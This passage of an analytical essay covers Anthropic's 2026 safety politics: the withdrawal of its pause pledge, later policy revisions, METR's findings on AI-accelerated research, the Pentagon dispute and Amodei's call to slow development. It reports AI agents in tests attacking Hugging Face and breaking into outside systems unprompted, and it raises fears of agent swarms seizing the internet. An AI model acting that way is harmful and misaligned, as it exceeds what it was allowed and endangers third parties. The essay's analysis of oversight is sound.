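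Ngo argued that outsiders cannot tell whether someone wants power to protect the world or simply wants power, because both behave in much the same way. People therefore judge both by how much power they are gaining, and resist. He also expected the fight to get harder as more people realised how much control over AI is worth, because politicians and others who are very good at winning power struggles would join in. He advised safety advocates to inform the public and prevent any group, including their own, from gaining too much power. He also advised them to stop thinking it was their job to ensure a good outcome, because that leads them to try to control everyone else.

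The Trump administration would probably have fought state AI regulation even without Anthropic, though Anthropic made itself a convenient target. Sacks treated the company's warnings as a bid for advantage, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the administration had opposed AI regulation before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed limiting federal money for states with burdensome AI rules.

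Later events fit less well. Anthropic was much richer and more powerful in 2026 than in 2025, yet after Mythos the White House moved towards some of what the company had asked for. Officials considered a compulsory review of powerful models before release, then settled on a voluntary one in June. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a government centre test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. Also in June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill with the same core duties as the state laws, though it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The visible danger seems to have changed more minds than anything Anthropic did differently. Ngo had also predicted that more people would join the cause as AI became more capable.

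His warning about stronger players also looks sound. Anthropic had wanted officials to take its models seriously, and on 12 June 2026 the government responded by using export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

So far, legislators have been less divided than one reader of Ngo's essay suggested. The reader objected that more modest tactics would not have helped much, because almost any prominent issue in American politics ends up dividing the parties. But California's Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. The Illinois House approved SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

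## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the duty to pause from its scaling policy. American legislators had already left that duty out of their versions of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had still publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company gave competition as its main reason for the change, which came in the same week as its talks with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

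### How the pledge worked

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic rated its models at the time ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Each level required safeguards against misuse by customers and security against theft of the model's weights.

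Anthropic's policy required it to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips, and at least every three months. It also called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the next level. If a model reached that level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training or releasing such models until they were.

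The policy gave Anthropic's safety staff a deadline that managers could not easily ignore, because a commercial launch depended on meeting it. Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up its ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. The company first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The pledge's exception for dangerous rivals was narrow at first. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

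After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had broken the letter of its policy in a few small ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the danger minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

### The changes before 2026

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge but relied more on judgement. Anthropic no longer had to use tests chosen in advance, and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It could wait up to six months between full assessments, and it dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. A model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, which had triggered stronger safeguards, now triggered only more tests and faster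 preparation. Version 2.0 also widened the exception for careless rivals, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic promised to press the American government to act.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, two months later, exempted ASL-3 security from having to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from many customers getting round the filters, not from a few employees stealing weights. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change only days before it first had to meet the standard.

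Most of these changes had a sensible technical reason. Together, though, they replaced thresholds set in advance with the company's judgement at the time, and a promise to stop at a threshold is weaker if the company can decide later where that threshold is.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to one of the policy's thresholds. Under version 2.1, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

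### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic stops training or release | Anthropic publishes its view of the risk and explains its decision |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards as an exception | Anthropic promises the strictest standards only if its rivals meet them or it has a clear lead |
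| Security against theft by states | Anthropic must have it at higher levels | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A recommended safety case at a higher threshold |
| Future safeguards | Requirements up to two levels ahead | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals |
| Reporting | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some unreleased models |

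Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out recommendations for the industry alongside the company's own plans. It recommends that, at the threshold for automated research, a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including spies working for a major power and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards on its own, but it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do.

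The Roadmap replaces requirements with public targets, which Anthropic can change but says it will try not to weaken just because it is failing to meet them. One target was to start research into unusually strong security, and the company met it by April 2026. In May Anthropic moved the first deadline for that research from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more ordinary security improvements first. That may well have been the right choice, but it shows that a target binds the company much less than a rule that delays a launch.

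Risk Reports are the more valuable addition. In them, Anthropic must assess the total danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic may argue that its models add little danger because rivals' models are just as dangerous, but if that argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers "highly capable" models, those past the threshold for automated research, and when the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

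### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which deals with competitors. There are two:

1. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
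2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards is also in the appendix, but it does not necessarily require a delay.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards. The promises also do not apply to a model that could help make biological weapons but has not passed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has promised ASL-3 protections for such a model, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not provide them.

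The first promise resembles the 2013 model of an AI race, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic would use up any lead it had on safety, and the promise would then lapse, although the danger might be greatest at that point.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and a company can always consider pausing. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order an outside review and approve the reviewers, which is a real gain because the trustees have no financial stake in the result.

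Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Where a model once had to help a skilled team significantly, it now has to substitute for one of the few hundred experts in the world who could do the work. That sounds harder to meet, although the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) required the company to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report, but guaranteed a fully unredacted copy to only 200 or more employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. None of the four versions restored the pledge.

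### The case for dropping it

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change on two main grounds.

The first argument for withdrawing the pledge was that a pause by one company does not make the world safer if the others carry on. The least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose much of its influence and the frontier models it needs for safety research. The old policy measured the danger from Anthropic's own models, whereas the public should care about the danger from all developers' models. Anthropic admitted in the new policy that no such situation had yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

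The second argument was that the policy had set rules before the science could support them. Nobody could say in 2023 exactly which tests would reveal a dangerous model in 2026, or which safeguards would contain it. Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. Karnofsky also argued that developers cannot currently reach the highest security level on the think tank RAND's scale, which they would need against the most capable states. A company that promised to reach that level would have to stop development for good or break its promise.

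Fixed thresholds also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed one, because doing so could cost it a great deal of money. Anthropic's trouble with the entry-level researcher threshold is an example, since the people judging whether a model had crossed it worked for a company that would have extra duties if it had.

Karnofsky expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said in the policy that it might do so because of rivals' behaviour. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was making a binding commitment.

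### The case against

Critics mainly reply that the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold when competitors were moving fast. A company without competitors hardly needs to promise to be careful. Anthropic already knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023, but later cited competition as its reason for withdrawing it.

The exception for careless rivals further weakens the defence. If a reckless developer had been about to overtake Anthropic, the company could have used the exception and kept the pledge for every other case. The policy would have required it to do so openly and to lobby the government. Under version 3.0 Anthropic needs no exception, because continuing development is the default. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals had weaker ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens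 them if rivals do the same.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and later viewed it more favourably, but they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money, and it might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits the danger and then justifies the release is unlikely to have that effect. They also found that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

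Williams and Freund say the gains include the Roadmap, the reasoning in the Risk Reports and the coverage of unreleased models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections. But the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the most capable releases. They also argue that if collective action is the only solution, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. In June 2026 the company proposed compulsory testing, which partly addressed that criticism.

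On balance they prefer the new policy because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They compare three options: keeping the pledge and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it openly. The last is the most honest, but Anthropic had other choices. It could have kept a narrower pledge, such as a pause of a few months while outsiders examined a model, or let the trustees decide whether a rival's behaviour justified the exception. Either would have addressed most of the concern about falling behind and still have required the company to give something up.

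### Whether Anthropic has crossed the research threshold

The first hard case for the new policy is AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research would bring every other danger sooner, leaving less time to prepare. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant that AI's capabilities had to improve twice as fast or that researchers had to become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1.

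The difference is large. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its compute and its methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Researchers who work twice as fast will not necessarily achieve that, since they may still have to wait for chips or for experiments to finish.

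Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses it if three things are true together:

- Progress is at least twice as fast, or Anthropic expects it to be, as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained before AI gave much help.
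- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest past rate in July. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress without AI would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, and that AI brought it back to ninefold. That would fit two years of expected progress into one, because 3 × 3 = 9, so it would meet the test of speed in version 3.1. It would fail the test in version 3.4 because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect AI improving itself at an ever faster pace, and that a steady overall rate might simply continue. The reasoning is sound, but the company made the test harder to meet as its models were getting close to meeting it.

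Anthropic's first attempts to show that it was below the threshold did not convince outside reviewers. METR (2026) concluded in May that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold.

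On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate. A day later, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR, but she wrote in a personal capacity, had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

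Her reading is reasonable, but the evidence does not settle the matter. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and the threshold lies between them. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration easily meets the condition on automated research. The condition on future acceleration is less clearly met, because METR found a "significant risk" that progress would accelerate further, which does not mean it thought this likely. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, and METR's finding would have met that test. The answer may therefore depend on an edit Anthropic made four months earlier, in version 3.4, which changed "could" to "seems likely to".

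Anthropic makes the official decision. Cotra quotes its stock market prospectus, published that week, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply to METR from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder. He wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy and what further safety and security measures it was taking.

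METR's access is the best evidence so far that the new policy produces useful information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks. Anthropic shared results for unreleased models and let METR interview its staff. It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish wrote that it did so because the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a real danger, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

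Defenders of version 3.0 can also point out that Anthropic has been fairly open about nearing the threshold, as they had predicted it would be once an admission no longer meant a pause. Openness is easier now because an admission has so few consequences. Once Anthropic declares a model highly capable, outsiders must review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it, but the promises to delay in Appendix A would probably still not apply. For them to apply, Anthropic would need either clear evidence that no competitor was close or strong evidence that all its close competitors had their risks contained. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated researcher, which counts against the first condition.

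Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI that dramatically accelerated progress would have required security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause, publicly invoke the policy's exception, or deny that its AI had reached the threshold. Williams and Freund are probably right that it would not have paused, but either alternative would at least have damaged its credibility somewhat.

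In its Roadmap, Anthropic had expected AI might reach this point as soon as early 2027, and it planned to have most of its new safeguards ready by then. Its deadline for closely monitoring all its internal AI development is 1 January 2027, and its broadest security upgrade is due six months later. If Cotra is right, AI reached this point before those deadlines, and Anthropic has no general duty to wait for the safeguards.

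## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the week that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it refused to let the American military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Safety-motivated developers expect to gain influence by owning something that powerful institutions want. The American government wanted Claude, but it had other suppliers and could punish Anthropic for refusing.

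### How Anthropic came to work for the military

In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a contractor whose software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. The partnership let defence and intelligence agencies use Claude through Palantir's platform. Sarah Kreps, who runs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, finds this hard to reconcile with the company's mission. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* she asked, "What part of that is AI for humanity?" and added that many of Anthropic's staff had joined because of safety.

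In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users, and in July it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin describes this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

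Amodei has argued that declining to build advanced AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Anyone who believes that has a reason to supply the armed forces of democracies. Supplying the Pentagon also let Anthropic set limits on the military's use of AI, which an outside critic could not do. Its policy allowed analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

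Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to observe these limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The permitted uses were also broad. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

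### The breakdown of talks

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill people. That objection could disappear as the models improve. His objection to surveillance was about the law, which he said was not written with AI in mind. Officials have never had enough analysts to study everything they may lawfully collect, and AI could remove that limit without anyone breaking the law. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not have met his concern.

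The demand applied to other AI suppliers too. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over the department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

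Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

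The two sides kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

### The supply chain designation

Hegseth used two laws at once to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

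| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger it covers | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product or the information on it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
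| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The first designation legally barred Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, directly or through another contractor. Hegseth had also banned unrelated business in his public post, but the designation did not, and Lin found that section 3252 gave him no power to impose such a ban. Under the 2018 act, the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises that contractors have to do this only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

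In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But a Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it. The government later backed away from his claim. Michael also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", a complaint that hurt the government's case in California.

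Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked but could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for arguing with it. She had already suspended the measures on 26 March, so the widest bans were in force for about a month.

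Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and did not think the 2018 act required bad intent. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation because of how Anthropic had trained it. They relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident and found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act required malice.

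The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability is enough to justify the label, the Pentagon can exclude any developer it has fallen out with. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for a rehearing, saying the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

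The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals majority concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's advocacy played no part. Some evidence supports each view. Given the January order, Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work even if it had refused in private. But the refusal does not explain why the government tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, and Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

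On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

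### What refusing cost

Anthropic told the court in California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

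These figures come from a litigant, and the forecast assumed that all the bans would stand. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the second designation. The judges found the financial harm unclear and saw signs that Anthropic had benefited from its stand, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

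Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The $200 million agreement, spread over two years, was worth about 1% of that quarter's revenue. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was a much bigger threat because many large companies, including the cloud providers that Anthropic depends on, also sell to the military. The government's main leverage came from its power over Anthropic's customers and suppliers, and Lin's ruling removed much of that leverage.

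Anthropic did not know in February that a court would help it. It accepted the risk of a very large loss, which is good evidence that it meant what it said.

### OpenAI's agreement and the other suppliers

Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Like xAI, and later Google, it agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. OpenAI and the Pentagon also said they had agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it.

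Amodei was hardly neutral. A technical safeguard could in principle stop a forbidden request, which Anthropic's contract could not do, but the safeguard's value depends on who controls it.

Google's contract includes Anthropic's two limits, but only in an unenforceable "should not" clause, whereas Anthropic wanted a prohibition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a court brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity.

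### Who should decide lawful use

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a software company's chief executive. Officers also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is the government's best evidence that the company wanted a role in military decisions.

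The government also said that the limits were unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Speaking for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful uses.

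In reply, Anthropic agreed that the military should make military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, that it had set its limits because it knew how its models fail, and that it would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This largely answers the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto. A company that declines to provide something does not stop the customer from getting it elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had plenty of alternatives. The charge would be fairer against a sole supplier, or one the military could not replace quickly.

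Anthropic's technical knowledge is less relevant to surveillance. Whether the law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance is a political question, and the company's engineers have no special authority to settle it. But mass surveillance would give more power to the officials who wanted the decision left to them. An act of Congress would be a better safeguard than any supplier's terms, because it would bind the government whichever model it used.

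Anthropic's opponents have also used its warnings about AI against it. In November the same think tank urged the appeals court not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). When a developer calls its technology dangerous, a government can more easily argue that the state should control that technology.

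### How much bargaining power Claude gave Anthropic

The Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. Since each could walk away, neither had the bargaining power to make the other accept its terms.

Claude's quality made the break slower and less complete. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, less than two months after Trump's order, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's powerful cybersecurity model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The government was still defending the designation in court at the time.

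None of this changed the Pentagon's position on lawful use. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his explanation that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are considerably broader than the two limits Lin described.

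If Anthropic had never taken defence work, the Pentagon would probably have bought similar models from its rivals, and Hegseth's January order would have applied to them. The two limits lasted about two years, and if Parnell is right that the military wanted neither of the uses they banned, they may have prevented nothing. If Anthropic had given way in February, it would have kept its contracts, and the limits would have ended with much less public argument. By refusing, it forced the government to defend its position in public and won a ruling that protects other companies that criticise the government, but the Pentagon still got frontier AI on the terms it wanted.

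## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

In 2026, Anthropic failed to make the Pentagon accept its limits on military AI. That year it also tried to slow the whole industry's development of more capable AI. It held back one of its models in April, asked its competitors to slow down in September, and announced in November that it had delayed training its next model. Meanwhile, its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

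### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because the model could exploit software weaknesses as well as find them. On 9 June the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against the riskiest cyber, biological and chemical uses. The original Mythos stayed restricted.

Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic could delay partly because its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust agreed. He added that the delay came when "they felt they were leading the pack". A company that thinks it is ahead can expect to lose few customers by waiting two months. The episode gives some support to the idea that a safety-motivated developer will give up part of its lead to be cautious, but the wait was short and Anthropic's partners had the model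 throughout.

Restricting the release also did nothing to slow research, because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos. The company suggested that the model made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the strongest reading of that figure, that AI helped as much as having every employee work four times as fast. Even a much smaller gain would have helped Anthropic build the next model sooner. Holding Mythos back protected the public from misuse, but it may also have widened Anthropic's lead.

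### The summer's incidents

In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, with less serious results. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

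In July, worried employees of AI companies had also published a letter on slowing down, and two Anthropic researchers left shortly before Amodei made his own appeal. One of them, Jacob Coxon, accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). The other, Joe Benton, had worked on Anthropic's safety team and planned to evaluate AI from outside the company.

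### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

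Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so he thought studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This answers the objection that nobody would know what to do with a pause. It also weakens one of Anthropic's original reasons for building ever larger models, which was that safety researchers need them, because today's models may give those researchers enough work for years.

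He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
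3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is meant to let companies and governments see whether a developer is keeping its promises, and does not itself slow anyone down. This matters because restraint is hard to sustain when rivals can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms supports openness for the same reason.

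The second step would actually limit speed, but Amodei conceded that some useful coordination is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his suggestion that companies set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation. He wanted a slowdown to be combined with export controls on chips and better protection against model theft, so that America and its allies would stay ahead of China, whose government has little reason to welcome those terms.

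### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no comparable promise. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had developed. Anthropic had done that with Mythos, but doing so would not affect recursive self-improvement. Demis Hassabis also expressed support.

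Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump both disagreed. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

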